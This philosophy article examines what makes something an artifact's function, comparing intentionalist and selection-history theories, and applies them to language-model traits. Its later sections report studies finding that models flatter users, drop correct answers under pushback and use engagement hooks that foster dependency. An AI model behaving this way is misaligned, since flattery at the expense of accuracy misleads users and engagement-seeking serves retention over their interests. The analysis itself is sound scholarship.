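# Intended and selected functions of artifacts and AI model traits

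## What it means to say an artifact is for something

In philosophy, an artifact's function is what it is for, as distinct from everything else it does. A laptop fan regularly cools the processor and hums, and the same turning blades cause both effects, but only the cooling is its function. Philosophers disagree about why. Some say the function depends on what designers, makers or users intend, and others say it depends on the effects that led people to copy or keep the artifact. Both accounts give the same answer for a fan. They give different answers for objects with more unusual histories, and perhaps for AI models, which developers build on purpose but which turn out to have habits that no one planned.

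Physical inspection does not settle what a thing is for. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, imagines an archaeologist from Mars who digs up two small objects that look exactly alike on a ruined Earth. By measuring them and analysing their chemistry, she can rule out trousers, tyres and drinking vessels, but she cannot tell what they are for, or even whether each is a whole object or a broken part. The designer David Pye concluded that artifacts have no activities proper to them: "'Function' will not square with physics." Eaton replies that the facts that determine an object's function may lie outside the object, in its history.

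By a standard definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* breaks into three conditions, an artifact is an object that someone produces intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. Wood shavings are not artifacts because the carver did not mean to make them. The boundary is not sharp, though. People who keep walking the same line from kitchen to vegetable garden wear a path without meaning to, and it may be identical to one that somebody laid out. Philosophers have also proposed that software is an artifact, and an AI model fits the definition about as well as other software does. A model's habit is a feature of an artifact, much as the fan is part of the laptop, and it may be there by design or as a by-product.

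### The demands on a theory of function

A theory of function has to distinguish an artifact's functions from its side effects. How often an effect occurs is not enough to tell them apart. Eaton cites a survey in which people lost three of every ten paper clips and used only one in ten to hold papers together, yet holding papers together is still what paper clips are for. A beneficial effect is not always a function either. A steel belt buckle may save its wearer by stopping a bullet, but stopping bullets is not what the buckle is for.

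An account of function must also allow for malfunction. A fan that no longer moves enough air is a bad fan, but losing its hum does not make it worse and may make it better. Lynne Rudder Baker, in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, treats failure to carry out a function as a kind of error. Philosophers call functions "normative", in a non-moral sense, because they set a standard that actual performance can fail to meet. An item's "proper function" is what it is supposed to do in this sense, and the term leaves open where the standard comes from. A kitchen fire extinguisher has a proper function even if it has never put out a fire. So does a spoon with a hole in it, which can still scrub a pot but cannot do what a spoon should.

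Functions also help explain why things exist and have the shape they have. A laptop has a fan, with blades of a particular pitch, because the fan cools it, not because the fan hums. But the cooling happens after someone has built and installed the fan, and a later event cannot cause an earlier one. The two main families of theory start from different answers to this problem. Somebody may have intended the fan to cool the laptop, or earlier fans may have cooled earlier computers, so manufacturers kept making them.

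All of this applies to hearts and wings as much as to fans. The philosopher Marc Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, adds two demands that apply only to artifacts. One is that the first artifact of a new kind can have a function. Artiga's example is the first zipper, made by Otto Gideon Sundback, which was for binding two edges of cloth even though no zipper had done so before. It is much less clear that the first instance of a new biological trait has a function.

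The other demand is that an object can have a function that nothing of its kind has ever been able to perform. Philosophers call these phantom functions. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is for protecting people from the evil eye. There is no evil eye, so no nazar has ever protected anyone from it, but saying that the nazar has no function would seem to miss something about it. Together, the two demands mean that a thing can be the first of its kind, fail completely, and still be for something. Artiga gives the example of Sundback holding an early zipper that does not work and correctly thinking that its function is to bind edges.

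Philosophers disagree about how binding these last two demands are. A theorist who relies on past success can deny that a failed prototype has a function, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as a tolerable drawback. It finds the same denial far less plausible for phantom functions, since talismans, amulets and useless medicines are so common. Beth Preston, who defends a theory of that kind, sees the appeal of saying that an amulet has a function, but she thinks no account can meet every demand, and Artiga reports that she gives this one up. Baker takes a middle position, on which an object cannot malfunction if its function is impossible to perform. Artiga thinks this goes too far, because the amulet is supposed to have an effect and we can judge it against that. The evidence on all sides is largely what people find natural to say about examples. The case for accommodating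 malfunction is stronger, because repair and warranty claims depend on the distinction.

Suppose that a totem pole strengthens the identity of the group that puts it up, and that this helps to keep the practice going, although nobody in the group intends it or has noticed it. The sociologist Robert Merton called such effects latent functions. Artiga offers the pole as an illustration and gives no fieldwork to show that totem poles persist for this reason, but the example is still a good test of theories of function. A theory based only on intentions easily explains the amulet, which never produces its intended effect, but has difficulty explaining the pole. The reverse is true of a theory based only on past success. Both theories can explain the working fan. The first zipper favours the theory based on intentions, because it had no past success to explain its function.

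Artiga also prefers a theory that draws no hard line between organisms and artifacts, since many things lie in between. Breeders have steered the evolution of roses for centuries, so it is hard to say whether a rose's functions are biological or technological. AI models are similarly hard to classify. Programmers set up a process that changes the model, examine the results, and keep some and discard others, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line.

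### How developers make and release a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections, that produces text in response to text. Development begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next fragment of each passage in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant.

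Developers then refine the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from checking whether a sum is right, or from a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that flattered users, describes a mixture of signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight developers give each signal shapes the resulting model.

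This process produces a candidate version, which a company may or may not release. OpenAI puts candidates through automated tests and safety checks and has experienced staff talk to them at length. It then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate and the company compares their reactions with those of users who have a different version. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people choose when they see both, and how much people use the product. If the company is satisfied, the candidate replaces the current version. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of a single model, GPT-4o.

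At least two processes favor some alternatives over others. Training makes some responses more likely at the expense of others, and outside training, people pick one version of the model over another. It is debatable whether either process resembles the history that gives a wing or a hammer its function, but both could in principle preserve a habit because of what the habit does.

### Agreeableness and engagement-seeking

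A trait, for present purposes, is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make the idea measurable. They take any general property of a prompt and its response, give each pair a score *s* for how far it shows the property, and define the model's trait level as the average score, with each pair weighted by its probability:

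*T* = Σ Pr(*x*, *a*) · *s*(*x*, *a*)

Here *x* is a prompt and *a* is the model's response. Suppose a response scores 1 if the model adopts a user's wrong suggestion and 0 if it does not. If the model does so in 30 of every 100 responses, the trait level is 0.3. This definition applies whether or not anybody wanted the trait. Sometimes developers do want it. For example, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used reinforcement learning to target chosen beneficial traits and found improvements on dozens of tests of good behaviour. But Soubki and colleagues also describe "hitchhiker" traits, which rise or fall in training although the reward does not target them.

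The first of the two traits that matter most here is agreeableness, which AI researchers usually call sycophancy. It is a tendency to affirm or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count. Researchers still disagree about what should count, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out. Some study "substantive" sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts toward the user's, and others study "social" sycophancy, which can leave its judgment unchanged. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used separate tests to measure how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice.

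Their results also distinguish a trait's origin from the reason it persists. Yang and colleagues followed three openly documented models through training. In every comparison, the model already had at least 92% of its later sycophancy score before the stage at which developers train on people's preferences between answers. This is evidence against the common view that this stage creates the trait. It doesn't explain why the trait survives the later stages and the choice between versions, just as the origin of a mutation doesn't explain why a population keeps it.

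Engagement-seeking is behaviour that prolongs a conversation or brings the user back, whether or not this helps the user. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a narrower category, the "engagement hook", as a tactic that extends the chat, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Huang and colleagues tested 26 recent models for hooks and related behaviours. Unsolicited praise, one of the related behaviours, appeared in 54% of the checks for it. They built the test from messages that had already drawn such behaviour out of older models, so the figure does not estimate how often models praise users in ordinary conversation, but it does show that flattery is still easy to elicit.

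For some products, engagement is the declared goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined the models behind its chat characters over 15 versions to get more people to chat and to get them to chat more. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight publicly released versions beat the baseline on both measures. If those models have habits that keep people talking, then keeping people talking is an intended function of the model, and the theories mostly agree about such cases.

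The harder case is a model whose developers want accurate and useful answers. Suppose users return more often to a version that agrees with them, and the company keeps this version because they return, though nobody asked for agreement and perhaps nobody noticed it. Can a trait be kept in this way for an effect its developers did not intend, and is that effect then the trait's function? This is partly a question of fact, because agreement may have brought the users back or may only have accompanied something else that did, such as clearer writing. The rest is philosophical, and the answer affects what counts as failure. If the function of agreeableness is to bring users back, an agreeable model whose users drift away is malfunctioning, like a fan that spins but does not cool. If only intentions can confer functions, the users' return is a side effect, like the fan's hum.

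## Functions that come from the intentions of designers and users

Intentionalism is the view that artifacts get their functions from what people intend them to do. In the simplest version, an artifact has the function F if someone designs, makes or uses it in order to F. Artiga finds this idea in Karen Neander, John Searle and Lynne Rudder Baker. Neander explains the functions of organs by natural selection, but *Function and forethought in design* (Bamford 2021) quotes her as holding that an artifact's function is the purpose for which an agent designed it, made it or, at a minimum, "put in place or retained" it. Because retaining is enough, someone who had no part in making a thing can give it a function by keeping it for a purpose.

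The zipper prototype and the amulet are easy cases for this view, because the definition does not require an artifact ever to succeed. Sundback meant his first zipper to bind cloth, so it falls short of his purpose if it jams. People who wear a nazar can mean it to ward off the evil eye whether or not the evil eye exists.

Bamford defends the view with the example of New York City's fire escapes, which tenants used for other purposes. From 1860, the city required fire escapes on large tenements that had no fireproof stair inside. Many were flammable, blocked or badly built, and tenants stored belongings, dried washing and slept on them. Bamford argues that they were still for escaping from fire. The building rules explain why the escapes were there, and household use was an offence, though magistrates were reluctant to punish it.

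The simple view is very permissive, though. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The result is not a spacecraft, whatever the designer intended. Artiga imagines deciding, from his living room, that the Eiffel Tower is for birds to nest in. He would count only the intentions of people with some control over the object. De Ridder instead requires evidence that the object can do the job. These requirements give different results for the amulet, whose maker controls it but has no good evidence that it works.

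### Use plans

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas build the demand for evidence into a fuller theory based on the use plan, a series of considered actions that a person takes to reach a goal and that includes handling an object. A use plan for making coffee, for example, includes pouring water into the pot and putting grounds in the filter. *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009) describes designing as primarily working out and communicating such a plan, and secondarily designing a new object to go with it. Houkes and Vermaas call their account the ICE theory because it combines ideas from intentionalist, causal-role and evolutionist theories (Structure magazine 2014). Causal-role theories explain functions by what a part now does within a larger system, and evolutionist theories explain them by a history of reproduction.

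The ICE theory sets out when a person has good grounds for ascribing the function F to an object, relative to a plan:

- **I:** The person believes that the object has the capacity to F, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of this capacity.
- **C:** The person can justify both beliefs.
- **E:** The person devised the plan and passed it on to others together with these beliefs, or else received the plan from others along with testimony that its designer held them.

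Suppose Maria is building a garden shed with a screwdriver. Her plan is to fit the tip into the head of each screw, press and turn. She believes that the tool can turn screws and that this is partly why the shed will hold together, which satisfies condition I. She can justify these beliefs from experience or from the packaging, and an engineer at the factory could justify them with calculations and tests, so both she and the engineer satisfy condition C. The plan reached Maria from the designers through a chain of other people, which satisfies condition E.

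If she later prises open a tin of paint with the same tool, she is following a different plan. Houkes and Vermaas count use as proper when the plan has social standing, typically because recognised designers developed and communicated it, so a screwdriver is not a paint-tin opener even though people use it as one. Some objects have more than one such plan. People take aspirin in occasional high doses for pain and in low daily doses to prevent blood clots, so the same tablet is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under the other.

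The theory needs a small change to account for malfunction. De Ridder imagines that a practical joker has removed the microphone from his phone. Until he finds out, he can reasonably believe that the phone will carry his voice. Afterwards he no longer believes it, so condition I fails, although the phone is still for making calls. De Ridder therefore rewords the condition to require only the belief that the object *should* have the capacity, given what its designers communicated. A zipper prototype that jams can then have a function, provided Sundback had good reasons to expect it to work. The amulet is a harder case because condition C requires a justification from the wearer, and it is doubtful whether the word of other believers is good enough.

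Bamford argues that use plans leave out too much. Stage lighting affects an audience that follows no plan for using it, and a prison may be designed to look forbidding in order to deter people who will never go inside. He says these intended effects are functions just as intended uses are. His objection also applies to conversational software. Someone who asks a model to improve a letter plans to type the request, read the draft and revise it. Praise that makes her want to come back is not a step in that plan. If a developer intended the praise to have this effect, Bamford can call the effect a function directly. Houkes and Vermaas would have to find another plan, in which the company's staff use the model to keep customers.

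### Latent functions and accidental inventions

All these versions still have trouble with the totem pole that strengthens a group's identity without anyone intending or noticing it. An intentionalist can deny that strengthening identity is the pole's function. Merton wanted the idea of latent functions partly so that sociologists would keep investigating a practice even when they found no obvious purpose for it, but they can do that without the word "function". An intentionalist can also point to Neander's "retained". If the elders notice the effect and keep the pole because of it, the effect becomes an intended function from then on.

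Both replies are consistent, but they have a drawback. One reason for talking about functions was to explain why things are there, and if the example is as described, the initially unnoticed effect explains this both before and after the elders notice it.

Eaton argues against intentionalism with a different kind of case, in which an accident produces the artifact. Charles Goodyear was trying to make vulcanised rubber and succeeded when he spilled a mixture on a hot stove. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed malaria treatment. Frank Epperson made the first popsicle when he left a fruit drink with a stick in it outdoors on a freezing night.

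These accidental inventions do not favour either theory. In each case, somebody noticed what the accident had produced and decided to make more of it for a purpose, so the intention came after the accident but before there was a product. Eaton herself says that someone notices the desirable performance and picks it out for copying. She calls this selection, but an intentionalist can describe the same decision as an intention. To favour one theory over the other, a case would need a feature that people keep because of an effect none of them has noticed. The totem pole may be such a case, and so may a model's habit of agreeing with users.

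### Whether a goal can get into an object

Eaton also objects, more basically, that it would take "magic or something like it" for a maker's goals to pass into an inanimate object. An intentionalist can answer that nothing has to pass into it. A ring belongs to its owner because of what people did and agreed, not because of anything in the gold. De Ridder likewise treats function as a relation between an artifact and the people who design and use it. It is hard to see how Eaton could object, since a history of selection lies outside the object just as a designer's plan does, and she herself answered Pye that the facts that determine a function may lie in an object's history.

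De Ridder gives a social explanation of how one person's purpose can set a standard for an object that belongs to somebody else. Buyers rely on designers to be competent and to tell the truth about what they make, and the law supports them in this. If a buyer's car does not start one morning, he can say that it ought to, and he could have said so on the day he bought it. If the drone of the engine usually sends a child to sleep but fails to one evening, he can only say that he expected it to work. I find this the most convincing part of the intentionalist case, but it makes the standard depend on what designers tell people, so a designer's secret purpose would carry less weight.

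### When makers and users disagree

Makers can be wrong about what their inventions are for. According to Eaton, Edison saw the phonograph as a tool for dictation, talking books and preserving the last words of the dying, and he resisted its use for music. Amie Thomasson gives inventors more authority. She holds that the inventor of a new kind of artifact decides what counts as one, and can no more be mistaken about this than parents can about the name they give their child.

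Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, tests this on the telephone. Suppose that Alexander Graham Bell meant it as an aid for people who were hard of hearing, and that later users took it up as a way of talking over long distances. If the inventor has the last word, every telephone is a hearing aid. Koslicki considers four ways out:

- We could describe Bell's intention more broadly, as an intention to turn sound into electronic signals, but he had something more specific in mind.
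- We could add the users' function to Bell's, but then hearing aids and telephones are the same kind of thing.
- We could let the intentions of either makers or users count, but this does not settle what happens when they conflict.
- We could say, with Simon Evnine, that users who repurpose an artifact and establish a new practice thereby create a new kind of artifact and become its authors.

Koslicki takes Evnine's proposal most seriously, but it doesn't help when makers and users share the same mistake. Everyone who makes or uses an amulet such as the nazar may think that it repels evil spirits, but Koslicki suggests that it might really be a piece of jewellery. Her argument, though, is mainly about what kind of thing an object is. Someone could agree that the nazar is jewellery and still say that it is for protection.

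Beth Preston asks why designers should have priority. If a designer's purpose settles an artifact's function, a user's purpose should do so equally. Bamford replies that designers have an obligation to users. A design starts from a brief that sets out what the artifact has to do and under what conditions, and this normally reflects what users will want. He also rejects Daniel Dennett's view that users decide what an artifact is for. A spectator who flees a burning stand by jumping over the railings has not turned the railings into an exit. The Australian building code gives exits their function before anyone has built the stand, requiring 1.25 metres of exit width for a stand that holds 120 people and 3 metres for one that holds 280.

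This reply works best when designers want what users want, but companies also have aims of their own. In *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, Vaesen (2011) describes how W&T Avery redesigned a shop scale with fewer parts to make it easier to assemble, although it did the same job as before. BMW chose reversible joints so that it could dismantle old cars and sell the components. Vaesen does not call such aims functions, because a car is for driving, not for dismantling. But Neander's clause applies to features as well as to whole products. BMW made the joints reversible so that it could dismantle cars, so dismantling is what their reversibility is for.

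### Whose intention counts in an AI company

Many people in an AI company have some say over a model. A researcher may want it to give accurate answers, a product manager may want users to come back every week, and an executive may want subscriptions to pay for computing. On the simple view that one agent's purpose is enough to give an artifact a function, the model has all three functions. This becomes a problem when the purposes conflict. A flattering but inaccurate answer that brings a user back would be a success by the product manager's standard and a malfunction by the researcher's.

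Artiga's requirement of control excludes few of the people whose intentions might set a model's function. The researcher shapes the training, the product manager may recommend a version for release, and the executive can stop it. The use-plan theory does more to narrow the options. Users follow a plan for getting help, while staff follow a plan for earning money by offering that help, and the model can have a function relative to each plan, as aspirin does. The users' plan is the better candidate for setting the proper function, because the company communicates that plan when it sells the product.

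Bamford's idea of a brief suggests a way to identify what the company as a whole intends. If the company adopts a written account of how the model should behave, and staff work to it, that document is better evidence of a collective intention than any one employee's hopes. Similarly, a city can intend its fire escapes for escape even if one councillor voted for them as a favour to a builder. But a company may also have an unwritten brief, made up of the targets that managers reward staff for meeting. When the two briefs conflict, the company's response is probably the best guide to what it intends.

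### Metrics, traits and effects

Whether a trait has an intended function also depends on what exactly someone intends. A team that wants the share of users who return within a week to rise from 40% to 45% intends a change in a metric, and may have no idea what will cause it. A second team that wants the model to agree more readily, because it thinks users find arguments unpleasant, intends a trait. A third team makes the model more agreeable so that users will return. This team intends the trait's effect, and only in this case does agreement have the intended function of bringing users back.

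A team that intends only to improve the metric may still give the model as a whole the function of bringing users back, as Meta did with its chat characters. But a function of the whole does not belong to every feature, just as a car's rattle is not for driving even though the car is.

Foreseeing an effect is also not enough to make it an intended function. Vaesen cites an estimate that Microsoft released Windows 95 with over 13,000 defects, which it planned to fix later because releasing early was profitable. The company accepted the defects but did not intend them to serve any purpose. A team trying to increase return visits might likewise accept some extra flattery from its model without intending the flattery to do anything.

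However, accepting a trait can turn into intending its effect. Artiga describes a gardener who knows that his neighbour is allergic to some wild plants in the gardener's garden and deliberately leaves them uncut. He did not plant them, but they now have the function of annoying the neighbour. A company would be in the gardener's position if it discovered that agreement was bringing users back and left it in the model for that reason, but not if it left the trait alone because removing it was expensive.

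### What developers say they intend

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and say that the company is still bringing its systems into closer alignment with it, so it resembles a design brief more than a description of the finished product. In the February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (wphillipmoore, 2026), OpenAI opposed sycophancy, writing that the assistant should not say yes to everything "like a sycophant" and may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests.

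In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI denies that its goal is to hold people's attention and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also says that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, and that it expects people who get real help to subscribe for the long term. So OpenAI wants users to return because the model has helped them. If they return because it flatters them, the return rate rises without the help it is supposed to indicate.

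In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says that it wants its model, Claude, to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest and caring about the world. It adds that commercial success pays for research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the constitution also addresses sycophancy, and quotes Anthropic's Amanda Askell as saying that it is all right to tell people things that are hard to hear. An earlier Anthropic text, the "soul document", as quoted by wphillipmoore, says that Claude should avoid sycophancy, and should avoid fostering "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" where this is not in the person's genuine interest.

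Companies have an interest in publishing good intentions, so these statements are not conclusive. They are better evidence than advertising when developers act on them. Anthropic says it uses the constitution in training and that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though it warns that the model's outputs may not always conform to it. OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users, which is also evidence that it did not want the trait, at least in that form. But some people with control over a release may want something different from what the company officially states.

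Claude is still sometimes sycophantic. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. These are failures by Anthropic's stated aims, and on an intentionalist theory their persistence alone does not give them a function. The sycophancy would acquire a function if someone who decides on releases learned that it kept people coming back and left it in for that reason.

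## Functions that come from a history of selection

The second family of theories bases function on history rather than on anyone's wishes. If flattery is in the current version of Claude because of an effect it had in earlier versions, then producing that effect is its function, even if Anthropic's staff dislike it.

The philosopher Larry Wright gave this idea its shortest form in 1973. On his formula, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, treats as the core of most later work, X has the function Z if two things are true:

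- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Under the formula, cooling is a laptop fan's function but humming is not. Lucky benefits, such as the belt buckle stopping a bullet, are not functions either. The formula does not refer to designers or genes, so it applies to hearts as well as fans.

Wright's formula also gives functions to rocks, which is a problem. Godfrey-Smith, adapting a case from Christopher Boorse, imagines a small rock that holds up a larger one in a fast stream. If it stopped doing so, the current would wash it away. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, and it can hold up the larger one because it is there, so by Wright's formula this is its function. But nobody would say that the small rock had malfunctioned if it slipped.

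Wright's use of "because" raises another difficulty. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that Wright thought X might be there now because X does Z now, not because things like X did Z in the past. She objects that he never explains how one present fact can cause another in this way. In her own theory, a thing's function depends on its history.

### Copies and products

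Millikan's theory, which she first published in 1984, gives an item a proper function in either of two ways. Roughly:

- **Direct:** The item is a copy of earlier items that did F, thanks partly to the features that the copying preserved, and it exists because they did F.
- **Derived:** A producer that itself has F as a proper function made the item, and making such items is how the producer normally gets F done.

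The definition is recursive because its second clause uses the notion being defined. A chain of producers therefore has to end in something with a direct function.

Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, says that B copies a feature of A if B has that feature because A had it, and B would have been different in that respect had A been different. The marks on a photocopy meet this condition, but a child's left arm does not, because two parents who had each lost their left arm in childhood would still have a child with two arms. Organs qualify indirectly, because the genes that build them are copies of earlier genes. Many artifacts qualify more directly. A factory that models this year's fan on last year's would have made a different fan if last year's had been different.

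The small rock in the stream fails the test because it is not a copy of anything. But copying is not enough for a function. The Earth's position and speed at one point in its orbit lead to the same position and speed a year later, and a different speed last year would have meant a different speed this year. By the test, each year's motion copies the last, though the orbit is not for anything. Millikan therefore also requires selection among alternatives. As Roloff sets out her full definition, an item with the feature C has the direct function F if:

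1. Some of its ancestors did F.
2. Among a set of things that included those ancestors and others without C, having C went together with doing F, partly because C helps to cause F.
3. This correlation helps to explain why the item exists.

Suppose a manufacturer tests two laptop fans. Steeply pitched blades keep 90 of 100 laptops cool, while flatter blades keep only 40 of 100 cool. If the manufacturer keeps making steep blades because of this result, the later blades meet all three conditions, and their steepness is for cooling.

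In Millikan's account, an artifact can also have a derived function, which it gets from its maker's intention. Millikan holds that an intention is a product of selection and has a proper function that matches its content, so the intention to open cans has the function of getting cans open. A device built to carry out this intention inherits that function. It is a can opener even if it works on a new principle, resembles no earlier can opener and never opens a can. Millikan recalls Christopher Robin, who built a train brake out of string and called it a very good brake that hadn't worked yet. She thinks the joke is that he calls it very good, and she sees nothing odd in his calling it a brake.

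One artifact can have both direct and derived functions. Suppose a style of jug has stayed in production because its narrow spout pours without dripping. A potter who doesn't know this copies the spout because she wants her jug to look elegant. Her spout has the direct function of pouring cleanly, because earlier spouts did so and that kept the style in production for her to copy. It also has the derived function of looking elegant, because she intends it to. If the spout pours well but looks clumsy, it performs its direct function and fails at its derived one.

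The two kinds of function can conflict. *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024) gives Millikan's example of the words "pass the salt." Their direct function is to get a listener to pass the salt, but a speaker who says them sarcastically may want the reverse. So under Millikan's theory, functions can come from both designers and history, and a model's trait can have one function that developers gave it and another that they never thought of.

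### How an earlier effect explains a later feature

Selection theories explain a feature by the past effects of its predecessors, so they do not require an effect to precede its cause. Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which appear to deter biting flies. In the past, striped zebras suffered less from flies and left more offspring than zebras without stripes, which is part of the reason their descendants have stripes today.

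In this way, selection explains facts about populations. Garson doubts that it can explain why a particular zebra has stripes, which seems to depend on the genes the animal inherited and how it developed. A selected trait does not have to be common. Among ruffs, a species of wading bird, about 1% of males look like females, and their unusual features still have functions because selection can maintain a trait at a low frequency.

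This view easily explains malfunction. An item's function depends on its history, so an item can have a function that its present condition prevents it from performing. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still for pumping, because its ancestors pumped. A kind of item can even have a function that most of its members never perform. Most shotgun pellets hit nothing, as Eaton notes, but people keep making them because a few hit something.

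History also helps determine when a failure counts as a malfunction. A desk lamp that gives no light under water is not malfunctioning, because it only has to work in normal conditions. Applied to lamps, Millikan's account defines normal conditions as those like the conditions in which earlier lamps gave the light that kept people making them. She rejects defining them as the average conditions of the universe, which is mostly cold and empty. Normal conditions also vary between kinds of things, since being under water is normal for a shark but not for a mouse.

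If function depends on history, two identical objects can differ in function. Millikan imagines that scattered molecules collide by chance and form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart pumps blood as well as the original does, but it has no ancestors, so on her theory pumping is not its function, and it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. Many people find this absurd. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, rather than describing what people have in mind when they talk about functions. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which resembles gold without being gold.

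Neander similarly holds that a trait's biological function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. Unlike Millikan, she defended this as an analysis of the concept of function. She therefore has to answer the objection that William Harvey knew the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. Millikan can set this objection aside because, on her theory, Harvey could know the function without knowing about natural selection, just as people could recognise water without knowing any chemistry.

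### Selection for and selection of

A feature can survive a process of selection without contributing to that survival. Elliott Sober's example is a child's toy, a closed tube with several shelves across it. Each shelf has holes, which get smaller from shelf to shelf towards the bottom. The balls inside come in several sizes, each with its own colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness, because their small size let them through the holes.

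The second condition in Millikan's definition rules out properties like greenness, which goes together with reaching the bottom but does not help to cause it. The thump of a heart likewise goes together with the pumping, but thumping is not a function of hearts, because a silent pump would have served just as well.

Painting the toy's small balls red and shaking it again would show which feature matters. For most artifacts it is too late to run such a test, so the evidence has to come from cases where the features happened to occur separately. If a firm's best-selling kettle is red and also boils quickly, its sales alone will not show which feature people were buying it for, though sales of a slow red kettle and a quick white one might. The same applies to a language model that both agrees with its users and writes more clearly than its rivals.

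Selection also requires alternatives, and a trait may be useful without ever having had one. Godfrey-Smith describes fruit flies that grow into smaller adults in warm places because warmth speeds up the chemistry of their development. A larger body helps a fly avoid drying out. In one Middle Eastern population, the warm places are humid and the cool places are dry, so the flies grow larger where they most need to retain water. Around Puerto Rico, the warm places are dry, and the flies there are small even though a larger body would help them. The link between temperature and size is inevitable given how the flies are built. Godfrey-Smith concludes that adjusting size to moisture is not a function of this chemistry, even where it helps the flies, because the benefit does not explain why the chemistry is there.

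### Why recent history matters more than origin

A trait may persist for a different reason than the one it first appeared for. Godfrey-Smith argues that a trait's functions are the effects that have maintained it during recent selection. This fits the way biologists talk, since they often contrast an "evolutionary" explanation of a trait with a "functional" one. If function depended on why the trait first appeared, the two explanations would be the same.

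The Basset Hound's long ears are a clear example from breeding. According to Eaton, breeders developed the dog to track small game, and its long ears helped to trap scent. Americans have not hunted with Bassets for a very long time, and the ears are prone to infection. Breeders still choose long-eared dogs, but now because people find the ears cute. Trapping scent explains how the breed got its ears, while cuteness explains why this year's puppies have them. If people stopped caring about how cute the ears are, breeders would have little reason to keep them so long.

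John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter set aside a trait's history and hold that its function is the effect through which it is now disposed to succeed in the future. Their theory gives a function to a useful trait that has only just appeared, which a historical theory cannot do. But a disposition to succeed in the future does not explain why the trait is here now, and that explanation is what made functions interesting.

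"Recent" has no exact limit, and for artifacts it may mean a few product cycles rather than thousands of years. Because the emphasis is on maintenance, a trait's origin does very little to determine its function, whether the trait is a hound's long ears or a language model's flattery.

### Whether functions require copying

Millikan's copying requirement excludes the rock in the stream, but as Godfrey-Smith recognises, it also makes it hard to account for learning in people and animals, which Wright's simpler formula could cover. A brain state may come to control a movement because it reliably indicates something in the surroundings, and it is hard to see that state as one of a line of copies.

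Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, drops the requirement that a trait be copied. He holds that a trait gets a function from an activity that made it reproduce more or last longer than its rivals, so long as this happened within a population. Brain cells do not have offspring, but some survive longer than others because of what they do. An infant may try several cries and keep the piercing one because it brings her father. Social institutions may also outlast their competitors. Garson mainly argues that philosophers accepted selection theories because these theories explain why a trait exists and how it can malfunction, and that persistence explains both just as well, which makes the insistence on copying look arbitrary.

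A function of this kind need not benefit its owner. Garson suggests that the brain's reward system might have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex, and acquire through learning the function of pursuing cocaine instead. Harriet Fagerberg objects that the theory allows such conflicts between functions. Garson accepts this but replies that the traditional theory allows them too, because group selection can favour the opposite of what individual selection favours.

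A history of selection may not be enough to give a trait a function. On a beach, soft rocks wear away faster than hard ones, so after enough time only the hard ones are left. Yet hardness does not seem to be *for* resisting erosion, and a rock that erodes anyway has not malfunctioned.

Garson's original answer was that scattered rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves, so that the hard ones help to wear down the soft. Garson replied that the members of a true population interact with many others and not only with their neighbours. John Matthewson's measure of this is linkage:

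*linkage* = actual interactions ÷ possible interactions

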